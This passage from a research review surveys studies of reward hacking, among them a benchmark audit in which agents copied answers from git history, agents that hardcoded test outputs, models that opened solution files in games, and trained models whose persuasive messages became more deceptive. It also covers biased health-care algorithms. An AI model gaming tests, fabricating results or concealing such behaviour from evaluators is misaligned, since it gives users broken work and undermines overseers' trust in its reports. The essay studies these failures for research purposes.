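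The assumption of a fixed objective matters even more to the middle positions, because most of them rely on repairing the objective later. Marklund and colleagues agree that specifying everything up front works poorly. Instead, a designer could correct the agent after seeing what it does, and the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of and learn more about people's wishes from its surroundings. Each of these reduces how much information the designer must supply at the start. Marklund and colleagues leave it to later research to determine whether the reduction is enough to avoid catastrophe.

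Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result on interactive updating gives some reason for optimism, but it assumes that people can inspect the world at regular intervals while the robot improves it in small increments. In the scoring example, an agent whose abilities jumped between two inspections could go straight from best-of-100 behaviour to best-of-100,000, and the person would never see the early decline that is supposed to prompt a revision. Phase transitions cause the same problem for early stopping, since a developer can't respond to a warning that never appears. Revision therefore works best where capability grows in small steps, the harm is bounded, and people can see what the proxy leaves out.

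It also requires a system that accepts the new objective. The robot in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model switches to whatever proxy it receives next, but MIRI expects a sufficiently capable system to resist the change.

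## What experiments on AI systems show

Most of the middle positions assume that AI systems exploit flawed proxies more as they become more capable. Several studies from 2026 that bear on this assumption seem to contradict each other, partly because "more" can refer to three quantities. Rate is the share of available shortcuts that a system takes. Opportunity is the number of shortcuts it meets, which depends on its tools and on how much work people give it. Severity is how far the result falls short of what people wanted when the system takes a shortcut. A new model can improve on one of these and get worse on another.

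### How agents earn their passing scores

Companies use benchmarks to compare AI agents, which are models that can run commands and edit files over many steps. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with automatic tests, and an agent gets credit for passing the tests no matter how it does so. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026), an audit by the data company Scale AI, reviewed 3,810 passing runs to see how the agents had passed. The runs fall into 29 groups, each covering one model on one of five benchmarks.

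The researchers call a pass unearned if the agent did not really do the task. They count it as a confirmed violation only if the record shows that the agent knowingly chose a concrete trick that affected the grade or was meant to. In one confirmed violation, the user had disclosed the first six characters of the correct answer, and the agent invented a constant that made its calculation produce a result starting with those characters. Other unearned passes lack such evidence. In one, the agent fetched a web page that returned only an introductory fragment, then claimed that the page ranked an artwork 17th on a list. The agent probably made up the ranking, but nothing showed that it was trying to exploit a weakness in the grading.

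The largest changes came on SWE-Bench Pro, where agents attempt coding tasks that human developers have already completed in real software projects. In some test environments, the project's history, stored in a system called git, still contained the developers' solution, so an agent could look it up and copy it.

The table gives results for three Anthropic models (Opus and Fable) and three OpenAI models (GPT). The last column covers only matched tasks, meaning tasks that the earlier models from the same company also passed.

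| Model | Tasks tried | Passed | Confirmed violations | Other unearned passes | Passes with no fault found | Violations on matched tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 70 | 66 | 22 | 0 | 44 | 12 of 49 (24%) |
| Fable 5 | 70 | 52 | 39 | 0 | 13 | 36 of 49 (73%) |
| Fable 5.1 | 70 | 36 | 4 | 0 | 32 | 4 of 36 (11%) |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 104 | 104 | 2 | 29 | 73 | 2 of 104 (2%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 104 | 71 | 2 | 31 | 71 of 104 (68%) |
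| GPT-6 Astra | 104 | 96 | 0 | 4 | 92 | 0 of 96 (0%) |

Violations by both companies' models rose steeply and then fell steeply. The samples are small, but the swings are too large for chance alone. The 95 percent confidence interval is 60 to 84 percent for Fable 5 and 4 to 25 percent for Fable 5.1. Fable 5 committed violations on 25 of the matched tasks where Opus 4.7 had not, and the reverse happened on only one. This is a little like the phase transitions reported in 2022, in which larger agents abruptly switched strategy.

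Fable 5 scored 74 percent on the benchmark and Fable 5.1 scored 51 percent, but Fable 5.1 had more than twice as many passes with no fault found. Choosing by score alone would therefore have favored Fable 5, the model that did less honest work. However, Fable 5 might have been able to solve some of the tasks it copied, so its 13 clean passes are a minimum estimate of its ability.

For OpenAI's models, the rise looks smaller if we count all unearned passes. GPT-5.1 Codex had few confirmed violations but 29 other unearned passes, so the total share went from 30 percent to 70 percent and then fell to 4 percent. Some of the increase in violations was therefore a change in the kind of unearned pass.

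### Whether the audit measures the models or their surroundings

Fable 5.1 passed fewer tasks than Fable 5, and the ones it failed to pass were mostly those on which Fable 5 had cheated. A model that stops copying an answer often fails the task, which removes the task from the calculation. Luo and colleagues checked how much this matters by looking at the 36 tasks that both models passed. Fable 5 committed violations on 24 of them, or 67 percent, compared with 11 percent for Fable 5.1, so the removal of failed tasks explains only a small part of the drop.

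The test environments are a bigger problem. The researchers used the runs as they were and did not equalize agents' access to the git history or the internet. A model can't copy an answer it can't reach, so the fall could reflect fewer opportunities to copy as well as a lower rate of copying when it was possible. The researchers explicitly decline to credit better alignment. Some routes must have stayed open, because Fable 5.1 still committed seven violations involving git across the five benchmarks, down from 33 for Fable 5. GPT-6 Astra committed one, down from 84 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures don't show how much of each drop is due to changes in the model.

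Opus 4.7 also had three attempts at each SWE-Bench Pro task, while the other models had one. A task counted as a violation if any passing attempt contained one, so Opus 4.7 had more chances to register a violation. The rise in violations from Opus 4.7 to Fable 5 may therefore be larger than reported.

One AI judge labelled each run, a second tried to overturn the verdict, and another model settled disagreements. To check the labels, two of the researchers labelled 39 runs by hand. They agreed with each other on 31, and the AI judges matched them on all 31. This is reassuring about clear cases, but it leaves out the eight runs the researchers disagreed on, where a judge is most likely to go wrong. Even a perfect record on 31 runs is also compatible with an error rate of about 9 percent.

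The effect of opportunity on violations is clearest when benchmarks are compared. Fable 5 committed violations on most of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks it passed, but on none of the 352 it passed in MCP Atlas, which tests tool use, and on one of 83 in Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work. A single cheating rate for Fable 5 would therefore mean very little. The drop in violations among later models was least uniform on Terminal-Bench. GPT-5.6 Sol committed 10 violations on matched tasks and GPT-6 Astra committed none, but Fable 5 committed one and Fable 5.1 committed two.

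Luo and colleagues then repaired three tasks. In one, an early fix removed the solution from the git history, and the recorded trick no longer worked when they replayed it. But a readable copy of the hidden test remained elsewhere in the environment, and one of seven new attempts found it. After they deleted the copy, four more attempts produced one honest pass and no further leaks.

In another task, agents had to reconstruct the description of an industrial robot. Three models had found the finished description online, each in a different place. Blocking individual addresses would have been useless, so the researchers cut off internet access. Each model then got three new attempts, and only one attempt, by Fable 5, passed. The fix worked, but current models now mostly fail a task that had seemed easy.

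### Tests that agents can see and tests they can't

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) reached seemingly the opposite conclusion about capability. They gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a file parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. Each agent received a written specification and a set of visible tests, and could revise its program repeatedly to pass them. The researchers then ran hidden tests on the program. The visible tests checked features one at a time, while the hidden tests combined them as a real user would. For a database, a visible test might join two tables or group some rows, and a hidden test would do both in one query.

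They measure reward hacking by the gap between the two pass rates:

$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{hidden}}$$

A program that passes all the visible tests and 35 percent of the hidden ones has a gap of 65 percentage points. The researchers argue that a program that met the specification would pass both sets, because the hidden tests add no new requirements.

Almost every model scored nearly perfectly on the visible tests. Stronger models did much better than weaker ones on the hidden tests, so the gap between their visible and hidden scores was smaller, but no model closed it completely. Zhao and colleagues ranked the models' strength by MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge that is a crude guide to programming ability.

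Larger tasks had the opposite effect and widened the gap. Its 90th percentile, the level that only the worst tenth of runs exceed, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. No task under 10,000 lines produced a gap above 21 points, while some tasks over 25,000 lines produced a gap of 100, where the program passed every visible test and no hidden one. Length accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21), since some short programs have features that interact in difficult ways and some long ones divide into independent parts.

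### Exploitation or plain failure

A large gap does not necessarily mean that an agent exploited anything. A student can do well on exercises and badly in the exam, usually because the exam was harder.

Some of the programs were plainly exploits. One agent was asked to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run. It computed the right outputs for the visible tests in advance and stored them in a 2,900-line table, and its "compiler" looked up each test and returned the stored answer. It passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. The search program around the agent kept the lookup table because it scored higher.

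But Zhao and colleagues found that deliberate exploits like this were rare. Far more often, the agent built each feature separately and the features did not work together. In the database task, the part that grouped rows could not recognize columns from a joined table. The researchers say this agent was not deliberately hacking. It had worked on what the tests measured without building the underlying structure.

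They also tested a compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under continuous human supervision, without using any of the SpecBench tests. It passed 98 percent of the visible tests and 83 percent of the hidden ones. Almost all of the difference came from faulty programs that it should have rejected, such as one that gives three numbers to a function that takes two. Its developers had tested it only on valid programs, so their proxy for a working compiler left out this kind of error checking, and the compiler lacked it. There was no sign that the model had tried to game the tests.

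One experiment helps to separate the two explanations by adding tests of combined features to the visible set. If agents neglected combined features only because nothing rewarded that work, the gap should shrink. In the database task, it shrank from 35 points to 9. In the compiler task it grew by 25 points, and in several others it barely changed, which suggests that the agents couldn't do the work. So both incentives and ability contribute to the gap, in proportions that vary by task.

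The mix of failures from inability and deliberate exploits matters a great deal for forecasting. Greater capability should reduce failures from inability, which seem to be most of what SpecBench records. It won't necessarily reduce deliberate exploits, which the Scale AI audit was designed to isolate. The two studies can therefore both be right, since stronger models may build better software but still copy the answer when it is available.

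The distinction matters less for users. Someone who relies on the visible tests gets a broken program in both cases, and on longer projects the program can be far more broken than the test results indicate.

More revisions by the agents did not reliably help, and the worst gaps persisted and often grew. In an earlier experiment that Zhao and colleagues include with the paper, agents tried to speed up small programs that run on graphics chips. The proxy was the speed of the small program alone, and the real aim was faster training of a whole AI model. The share of tasks with an improved proxy exceeded the share with a real improvement by 26 percentage points after 10 steps and by 58 points after 100. Capability and optimization pressure should therefore be considered separately, because a stronger model may start with a smaller gap and a longer search can widen it again.

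### Harder tasks

A stronger model finds any given task easier, and this may affect how often it cheats. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted shortcuts in simple text games so that a program could record whether a model used them, without a judge having to interpret its behaviour. Each game came with a set of files, including one that held the solution and another that contained the game's source code with a deliberate, exploitable bug.

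One experiment tested five models on three games at five levels of difficulty. Harder levels allowed fewer guesses in the word game Wordle, added disks in Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks, and scrambled the tiles more in a sliding-tile puzzle. For most combinations of model and game, models took shortcuts more often as the game got harder. Each combination had only 10 runs per level, so one extra cheat changes a rate by 10 percentage points, but the pattern recurred across the games.

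This could explain why capability has no fixed effect. A stronger model needs a shortcut less on the same task, but people use stronger models for harder tasks, where they may need one again. Roth and colleagues also found that models used a hidden solution less often when it was harder to reach, for example when it lay deep among other folders or was encrypted. A more capable model should be better at reaching it. Greater ability therefore makes both solving the task honestly and cheating easier, and the outcome depends on which gets easier faster.

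A wider comparison of 12 models shows no simple relationship between how well a model plays honestly and how often it cheats. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-5.1 won the largest shares of the games they played without cheating, at 58 and 57 percent. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 used a shortcut in 9.5 percent of runs on average, and GLM-5.1 in 26 percent. Gemma 4, the weakest honest player, cheated about as rarely as Claude Sonnet 4.6. Cheating rates also varied with the type of shortcut. GLM-5.1 read its opponent's private instructions in 60 percent of the relevant runs but opened the solution file in only 10 percent.

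Telling models not to cheat made them cheat less often but did not stop them entirely. Threatening to replace them if they lost made little difference, with Claude and Gemini cheating slightly less when threatened. When a model played ten games in a row and remembered the earlier ones, it often took several games to discover the shortcut. After that, the model almost always used the shortcut again.

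The main weakness of this design is that opening a file is not always cheating. In the standard version, the instructions gave the rules of the game but did not mention the other files, so a model might have looked out of curiosity. A weak model might also trigger the bug by accident. Roth and colleagues reply that models often acknowledged the rules in their written reasoning before breaking them. The repeated behavior supports their view, because an accident would not normally recur in game after game.

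### Larger models

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) varied model size more cleanly by training four versions of one model, Qwen3-VL, with between 2 billion and 32 billion parameters. Each version was given an image and a question, and had to answer harmless questions and refuse risky ones. The simplest training reward was based only on the form of the response and strongly favoured refusals, so a model could score well by refusing harmless questions. A much larger model from the same family then judged whether the responses were good.

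Under this reward, the share of responses that the judge classed as reward hacking fell with each increase in model size, from 42.6 percent to 33.2, 19.1 and 18.3. This seems to be the opposite of what the middle positions predict, but 54.9 percent of the largest model's responses were worse than those it had given before reinforcement learning. Average quality dropped by 0.98 points on a 10-point scale for the smallest model and 0.64 for the largest, so the average loss was only about a third smaller for the largest model, while its hacking rate was less than half as high.

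Improving the reward made as much difference as using a larger model. When the reward also checked responses against a reference answer, the hacking rate was 25.5 percent for the smallest model and 11.9 percent for the largest. Average quality improved at every size, but about a quarter of the largest model's responses got worse. Yao and colleagues then added a bonus for mentioning what was in the image, which they checked by looking for keywords. This raised the hacking rate at every size, because a model could earn the bonus by naming objects without using them in its reasoning. On a separate chart-reading task, where an AI judge checked the same kind of evidence, the rate fell from 10 percent to 8.5 percent.

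The benefit of size also depended on the training method. In a stress test, the researchers gave a large reward for one exact refusal phrase and penalized everything else. With one common training algorithm, the hacking rate fell from 67 percent in the 2-billion-parameter model to 46 percent in the 8-billion-parameter model, but with another it stayed at 67 or 68 percent.

These results come from one model family, with a judge from the same family, and the shortcut was refusing everything, which takes no skill and which even the smallest model could find. In the 2022 traffic simulation, by contrast, only the larger agents discovered the trick of never joining the motorway. Larger models may well be better both at resisting crude shortcuts and at finding subtle ones, but an experiment with only a crude shortcut could not show this.

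### Consistent errors and erratic ones

All of this concerns systems that reliably pursue the wrong thing. Sohl-Dickstein's suspicion was that capable systems may not pursue anything very reliably. He is one of the authors of Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), *The Hot Mess of AI*, which tests the idea by running a model many times on the same problem and asking how its errors vary. The method uses a standard decomposition from statistics:

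$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}$$

Bias is the distance between the average answer and the right one. Variance measures how much the answers scatter around their average. The researchers define error incoherence as variance divided by total error, so it runs from 0, when the model always makes the same mistake, to 1, when its mistakes have no consistent direction.

Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 13 has a squared bias of 9 and no variance, so its incoherence is 0. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half is right on average, so its bias is zero, its variance is 9 and its incoherence is 1. A model that alternates between 11 and 15 has a squared bias of 9 and a variance of 4, which gives an incoherence of 4/13, or about 0.31.

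Hägele and colleagues applied this to frontier models of summer 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3. The tasks were multiple-choice questions in science and general knowledge, software repairs, and questions designed to reveal unsafe attitudes. They also trained small models to imitate an optimizer, a procedure that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface.

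Their most robust finding is that longer reasoning or more actions came with more incoherent errors in every task and model they measured. Incoherence rose sharply when a model happened to think for longer than usual about a question. Giving it a larger reasoning budget made its errors slightly more consistent, but this effect was much smaller.

Larger models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions, but equally or less consistent errors on hard ones. Among the imitation optimizers, larger models reduced bias faster than variance, meaning they learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

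From this, the researchers infer that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like a system persistently pursuing a goal nobody gave it. In their example, an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the reactor melts down. They still consider flawed proxies dangerous, because if a developer trains a system on the wrong goal, the system could pursue that goal consistently. They think research on reward hacking becomes relatively more important.

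### Objections to the accident forecast

Critics first objected to the definition of incoherence. In ordinary speech, an incoherent agent is one that defeats its own purposes, but this measure describes only how random an agent's errors are. A model that almost never fails would count as highly incoherent if its few mistakes were random, even though it might be extremely effective, while a broken program that gives the same wrong answer to everything would count as perfectly coherent. This kind of measure could also count deliberate variation as incoherence, such as when a skilled poker player varies their play.

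Critics also objected to the extrapolation. According to one critic, larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones in most of the experiments, which makes size a poor basis for predicting that a superintelligence would be erratic. Small models imitate an optimizer poorly because they lack ability, which has little to do with what a capable system would aim at. The finding about task length may be nearly inevitable, since longer tasks leave more room for random slips. AI companies are also working hard to build agents that stay on course through long projects.

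The researchers conceded that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that their summary had overstated some implications, and they revised the summary to refer specifically to errors. But they maintained that companies are reducing the total number of errors without trying to change the mix of errors, and that measured trends are a better guide to future systems than thought experiments. They also argued that if a system secretly pursued its own goal, this would show up as bias. The critics answered that such a system might behave well while anyone was measuring it.

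The critics are right that we can infer little about superintelligence from the result. The finding about task length still matters for present systems, because it means that a failure on a long task may not recur in the same form. This makes some failures easier to catch, since something is obviously wrong if five runs produce five different answers. Hägele and colleagues also found that combining several runs makes the errors more consistent, but this can't be done for actions that can't be undone.

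The measure also detects almost none of the behaviour that the Scale AI audit found. It needs a definite target, such as the tests for a software repair, and an agent that copies the answer from the git history passes those tests, so the measure records no error. The games that Roth and colleagues used suggest that once a model discovers an exploit, it uses it very consistently. The same model can therefore show both erratic failures and systematic exploitation, and running it again would expose only the erratic failures.

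### Rate, opportunity and severity together

The total damage from AI systems exploiting shortcuts is roughly the number of opportunities, times the share the system takes, times the average harm of each. Suppose a company gives its agents 1,000 tasks in a year, 200 of which contain a shortcut, and the agents take 60 percent of those shortcuts, or 120. The next model takes only 15 percent, but because it is much better, the company gives it 10,000 tasks. If 2,000 of these contain a shortcut, the model exploits 300. If each failure also costs twice as much to fix because the tasks are larger, the total damage is five times what it was, even though the rate of exploitation fell by three quarters. At that lower rate and higher cost per failure, the total damage would have fallen only if the workload had less than doubled.

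These numbers are invented, but the studies give some reason to expect each part of the pattern. The rate shows no consistent trend. It rose and then fell sharply across successive models in the Scale AI audit, fell as model size increased in Qwen3-VL, and had no clear relation to skill in the text games. Severity, as far as failed tests can measure it, tends to rise with the length of the project. Opportunity varies so much between benchmarks that the same model can look honest or thoroughly dishonest, and it should increase as people give agents more tools and longer tasks.

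These results support a weaker premise than the one defenders of the middle positions usually state. Greater capability does not by itself make a system more inclined to exploit a proxy, and those who hold the dismissive view can fairly cite Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra as signs that developers may be able to reduce the rate of exploitation quickly. But total harm can still grow even if the rate falls, because it also depends on how much people delegate and how closely they check the results. The experiments measured failed tests, bad answers and stolen solutions to puzzles, so they can't show how large that harm would be outside a test.

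## Chronic misallocation by measured targets

Chronic misallocation begins when an institution has something scarce to distribute, such as medical care or attention, and uses a proxy for need because it can't measure need directly. A computer system becomes good at predicting or raising the proxy, and the institution allocates accordingly. Even without a clever trick or a malfunction, whatever the proxy leaves out gets less, like the uncounted third good in the earlier 12-unit example. The results still look good to managers, who judge them by the same proxy.

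### A health-care algorithm that predicted costs

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The programmes are expensive, so the health systems use software to choose patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product. By industry estimates at the time, such tools assessed about 200 million people in the United States each year.

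The software used a year of a patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and past costs but not race, to predict the cost of the patient's care the following year. The health system treated the predicted cost as a measure of need. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically, and doctors considered those above the 55th. Cost was a reasonable choice in some ways, because insurers record it precisely, sicker people usually cost more, and the programmes were partly meant to save money.

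The researchers compared about 6,000 Black patients with 43,500 White patients at a large academic hospital. The software treated the two groups almost equally when judged by its own target, cost. Among patients in the top 5 percent of scores, later care cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

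This was because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Everyone in the sample had insurance, but poorer patients can find it harder to travel to a clinic or take time off work, and the researchers also point to mistrust and discrimination. Software that predicted costs more accurately would not have solved this problem, since it would have more closely reproduced the gap between the care patients needed and the care they received.

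The researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until Black and White patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 percent, in a sample that was about 12 percent Black.

The simulation compared patients by the illnesses they turned out to have, which no software can know in advance, so the researchers also trained new algorithms on different targets. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of those with the highest scores when the target was total cost, and 26.7 percent when it was the number of chronic illnesses that flared up during the year. Changing the target nearly doubled the share, though it remained well below the simulation's 46.5 percent. The illness target was also worse at identifying patients with high spending. The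 patients it selected accounted for 12.1 percent of all spending, compared with 16.5 percent for those selected by the cost target.

### The repair and what followed

A revised model that also predicted chronic illnesses reduced the bias by 84 percent, according to *Research Insights*, a summary by the US health-care foundation NIHCM. The researchers measured bias as how many more chronic illnesses Black patients had than White patients with the same score, so about a sixth of that gap remained.

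Doctors corrected much less of it, although they saw information from patients' records before deciding whom to enrol. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2 percent were Black, only slightly more than the 18.3 percent expected if patients had been picked at random within each band of scores, at the hospital's actual enrolment rates. Picking those with the most predicted illnesses within each band would have produced 26.9 percent. Administrative rules also affected enrolment, so the doctors were not responsible for the whole difference.

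NIHCM reports that after the study, the researchers offered free help to remove bias from other health-care algorithms. *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, by Stoyanovich and Wood, includes the study in the readings for a university data science course. It is less clear how many similar products have changed their targets. The problem extended beyond one company, since an actuarial society had also evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms by how well they predicted costs. A developer who switched to predicting illness could have looked worse in that comparison.

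To find the flaw, the researchers also needed access to the software's inputs, its predictions and the patients' later medical records. Outsiders usually can't examine commercial algorithms this closely. Once the researchers could compare cost with health, fixing the flaw required only standard methods.

### Feeds ranked by engagement

Social media companies distribute attention, and Twitter (now X) did so by ranking tweets according to how likely it predicted a user was to engage with them, for example by replying, sharing or lingering. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested how well this proxy matched what users said they wanted.

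In February 2023, researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users and recorded the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Each user answered questions about both sets, mixed in random order. Comparing the two sets helps separate the effect of the ranking from users' own choices about whom to follow.

The researchers measured differences in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the answers varied in the chronological feed. By a common convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one. Tweets in the ranked feed expressed more anger (0.47) and more hostility toward political opponents (0.24), and they left users feeling worse about those opponents (0.17). The ranked feed made users feel angrier, but also slightly happier.

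When asked whether they wanted to see more tweets like the ones shown, users rated tweets in Twitter's ranked feed slightly higher overall, by 0.06, but rated its political tweets lower, by 0.18. Engagement was therefore a slightly useful proxy for what people wanted in general and a misleading one for politics. A company that looked only at the average would have missed the problem, and Twitter's own tests had found that the ranked feed increased time spent on the platform.

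Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on what users said they wanted, made up of the ten tweets each user rated highest out of roughly 20. This feed was less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility toward the user's own side. Hostility toward the other side stayed about the same. Asking people what they want therefore corrected one omission but left another, since users may not want to see their opponents at all. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets reduced hostility without showing users more from their own side, although this too was only simulated.

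The experiment captured each feed at one moment, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall. Other researchers, working with Facebook and Instagram, found that ranking had no significant effect on political polarization over periods of up to three months. So there is fairly good evidence that engagement ranking selects angrier material, but much weaker evidence that it changes people lastingly, partly because it is hard to attribute harms to feeds.

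### Models trained to win customers, votes and attention

Twitter's software could only choose among existing tweets, whereas a language model can write whatever raises the score. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to compete for simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches for real electronic products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news articles.

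For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two messages. Another AI system played 20 audience members with different biographies, each of whom chose between the two messages. El and Zou trained the model to produce messages like the winner. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. El and Zou then tested the models on new material, and GPT-4o judged whether each message was deceptive or otherwise harmful. The models had instructions to stay truthful throughout.

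In sales, training that used the comments raised the win rate against the original model by 0.5 percentage points for Qwen and 5.9 for Llama. The increases for Qwen and Llama were 3.0 and 4.9 points in elections, and 7.5 and 2.4 points on social media. The table shows how often the judge found each kind of problem before and after this training.

| Problem, as a percentage of messages | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
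|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Populist rhetoric in elections | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |

Nine of the ten rates rose. Text from one trained model described a watch case as silicone, a detail absent from the product description. Text from another put the deaths in a bombing at 80, when the figure in the article was at least 78. The exception was Llama's social media disinformation, which fell by more than a quarter even though its posts became more popular, so competing for attention does not always reward making things up.

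Some of the headline results are weaker than they appear. El and Zou's summary pairs a 6.3 percent gain in sales with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different versions of the training. The 14 percent rise is also small in absolute terms, from 2.28 to 2.60 percent, or about three more misleading pitches per thousand. The judge assessed the messages three times, and in two of those rounds it found identical rates before and after training. The increase in Qwen's social media disinformation is far more convincing, because the rate nearly tripled and hardly varied between rounds.

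The researchers repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, education, income and similar facts instead of biographies. The models again became more persuasive. On average, misrepresentation rose by 18 percent and populist rhetoric by 19 percent, but election disinformation did not change and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. Counting populist rhetoric as a harm is debatable, and El and Zou acknowledge that it can express genuine public sentiment.

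A test with human participants confirmed only part of the result. They preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 percent, close to the simulated gain. This suggests that what the models learned also persuades people. But the participants only said which of two descriptions would make them more likely to buy, while real customers can return a product, leave a bad review or complain to a regulator. El and Zou note that real users might penalize fabrication, which would reduce the problem.

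The training was also mild, since the model learned only from the better of two messages. The experiment shows that even weak optimization for popularity can increase deception. El and Zou did not vary the strength of the optimization, so the experiment can't show how quickly the harm would grow as optimization increased.

### Why the losses might stay limited

Economists have long studied what happens when one party, the principal, hires another, the agent, to act for it. The agent may know things the principal doesn't or do things the principal can't observe, and can use this to collect an agency rent, a gain beyond what it needed to take the job. The economist Robin Hanson drew on this research in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019) to challenge Christiano's slow scenario.

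Hanson thinks losses of this kind plausibly grow in proportion to the activity. Suppose a task is worth 100 to a principal, who loses 10 of that to a poor agent. If AI makes the task worth 1,000, a proportional loss is 100, and the principal keeps 900 instead of 90. The principal would be worse off than before only if the share lost rose from 10 percent to more than 91 percent. Hanson knew of no research on agency that predicted such a rise.

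That research identifies many things that make agents harder to manage, such as hidden actions, noisy results, agents who are hard to replace and agents who can easily coordinate. But Hanson says it has not found that smarter agents are worse, all else being equal. Models of agency typically assume that the agent reasons perfectly, yet the losses in them still tend to be modest. He imagines a twelve-year-old monarch who must hire people to run the kingdom, and doubts that the child would do better with less capable advisers. His view also has some historical support, since people have relied on more and more proxies since the industrial revolution while living standards have risen enormously.

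Several things limit an agent's gains in these models. A principal who expects to lose from an arrangement can refuse it, so the agent has to leave the principal some benefit. Competing agents will accept less, monitoring makes it harder to hide poor work, and courts enforce the contract.

AI could strengthen or weaken these limits. Developers can copy a trained model far more easily than an employer can train another worker, which should increase competition. But the copies share the model's faults, so replacing one with another may achieve little. People also tend to give more capable systems more complex work, which is harder to monitor.

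Human agents also follow rules that nobody wrote down. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, point out that contracts are incomplete and that culture and law supply the missing terms. A salesperson hired to increase sales normally knows not to make up what a product is made of, even if the contract never mentions it. They propose research on AI systems that could draw on such unwritten terms as people do. El and Zou's models were explicitly told to be truthful, and most of their deception rates still rose, so AI systems can't be assumed to follow rules left unwritten. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, addresses the same problem by applying the economic theory and the common law of agency to AI systems that carry out complex tasks with little supervision.

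### Agents more capable than their principals

Principals in models with perfectly rational agents are usually just as rational, which weakens Hanson's point about such agents. Reviewers who searched the literature in 2020 and consulted several contract theorists found only two papers in which the principal reasoned less well than the agent. Economists had little reason to study this case because they were usually interested in companies' dealings with workers or customers, in which the company is the more sophisticated party.

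Most of the models also assume that the principal knows every action available to the agent. A company that rewards a coding agent for passing tests may not know that the answers are still in the project's history, as they were in some of the benchmark tasks that Luo and colleagues audited. If a principal is unaware of a harmful option, the contract may accidentally reward it. Economists can easily model a principal who is unaware of some actions, but the bad outcome follows almost directly from that assumption, so such a model is little help in estimating how often it would happen with AI.

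Hanson replied that ordinary working relationships are full of such ignorance too. He argued that if it causes serious problems that existing models miss, modelling it would be useful, and the people worried about it should do so. This challenge is fair, but it leaves the case of a much more capable agent unstudied, so the existing models can't rule out large losses there. The models are better evidence about systems whose options people broadly understand, including the hospital's software.

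Christiano denied that his scenario needed unusually large agency rents. He thinks people could become richer in absolute terms while AI systems use ordinary rents to gain a growing share of wealth and influence. He compared this to the rise of China, which makes Americans better off in absolute terms unless it leads to conflict. If he is right, Hanson's argument limits people's losses on each task but not their eventual loss of power.

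The argument also leaves out people outside the arrangement, who bore most of the harm in the cases here. A principal's freedom to refuse a bad deal protects only the principal. In the health-care case, the health system was the principal, and it got the accurate cost predictions it had asked for. The patients who missed out had not chosen the software and could not replace it. A seller whose chatbot misleads customers may also profit while the customers lose, unless the law makes the seller pay.

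### Small losses and large totals

Small losses in individual decisions can add up to a large total. If the 97th-percentile rule applied to all 200 million people assessed each year, about 6 million would qualify automatically. In the hospital's data, changing the target from cost to illness raised the Black share by 12.6 percentage points. If the change had the same effect everywhere, about 750,000 places a year would go to different people. Nobody has shown that it would, so this figure only indicates the scale. Similarly, the increase in Qwen's social media disinformation means about 31,000 more false posts per million.

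Large total losses are compatible with Hanson's argument, because the benefits also add up over many decisions. A society that wastes 1 percent of its output every year is 1 percent poorer than it could be, however long this continues. But if the misallocation slows growth, the loss compounds. An economy that grows by 2 percent a year instead of 2.5 percent will be about 22 percent smaller after 50 years, although the difference in growth is barely noticeable in any single year. Ranked feeds might have a similar cumulative effect if people learn to write the angry posts that the ranking rewards, which would make even the chronological feed angrier.

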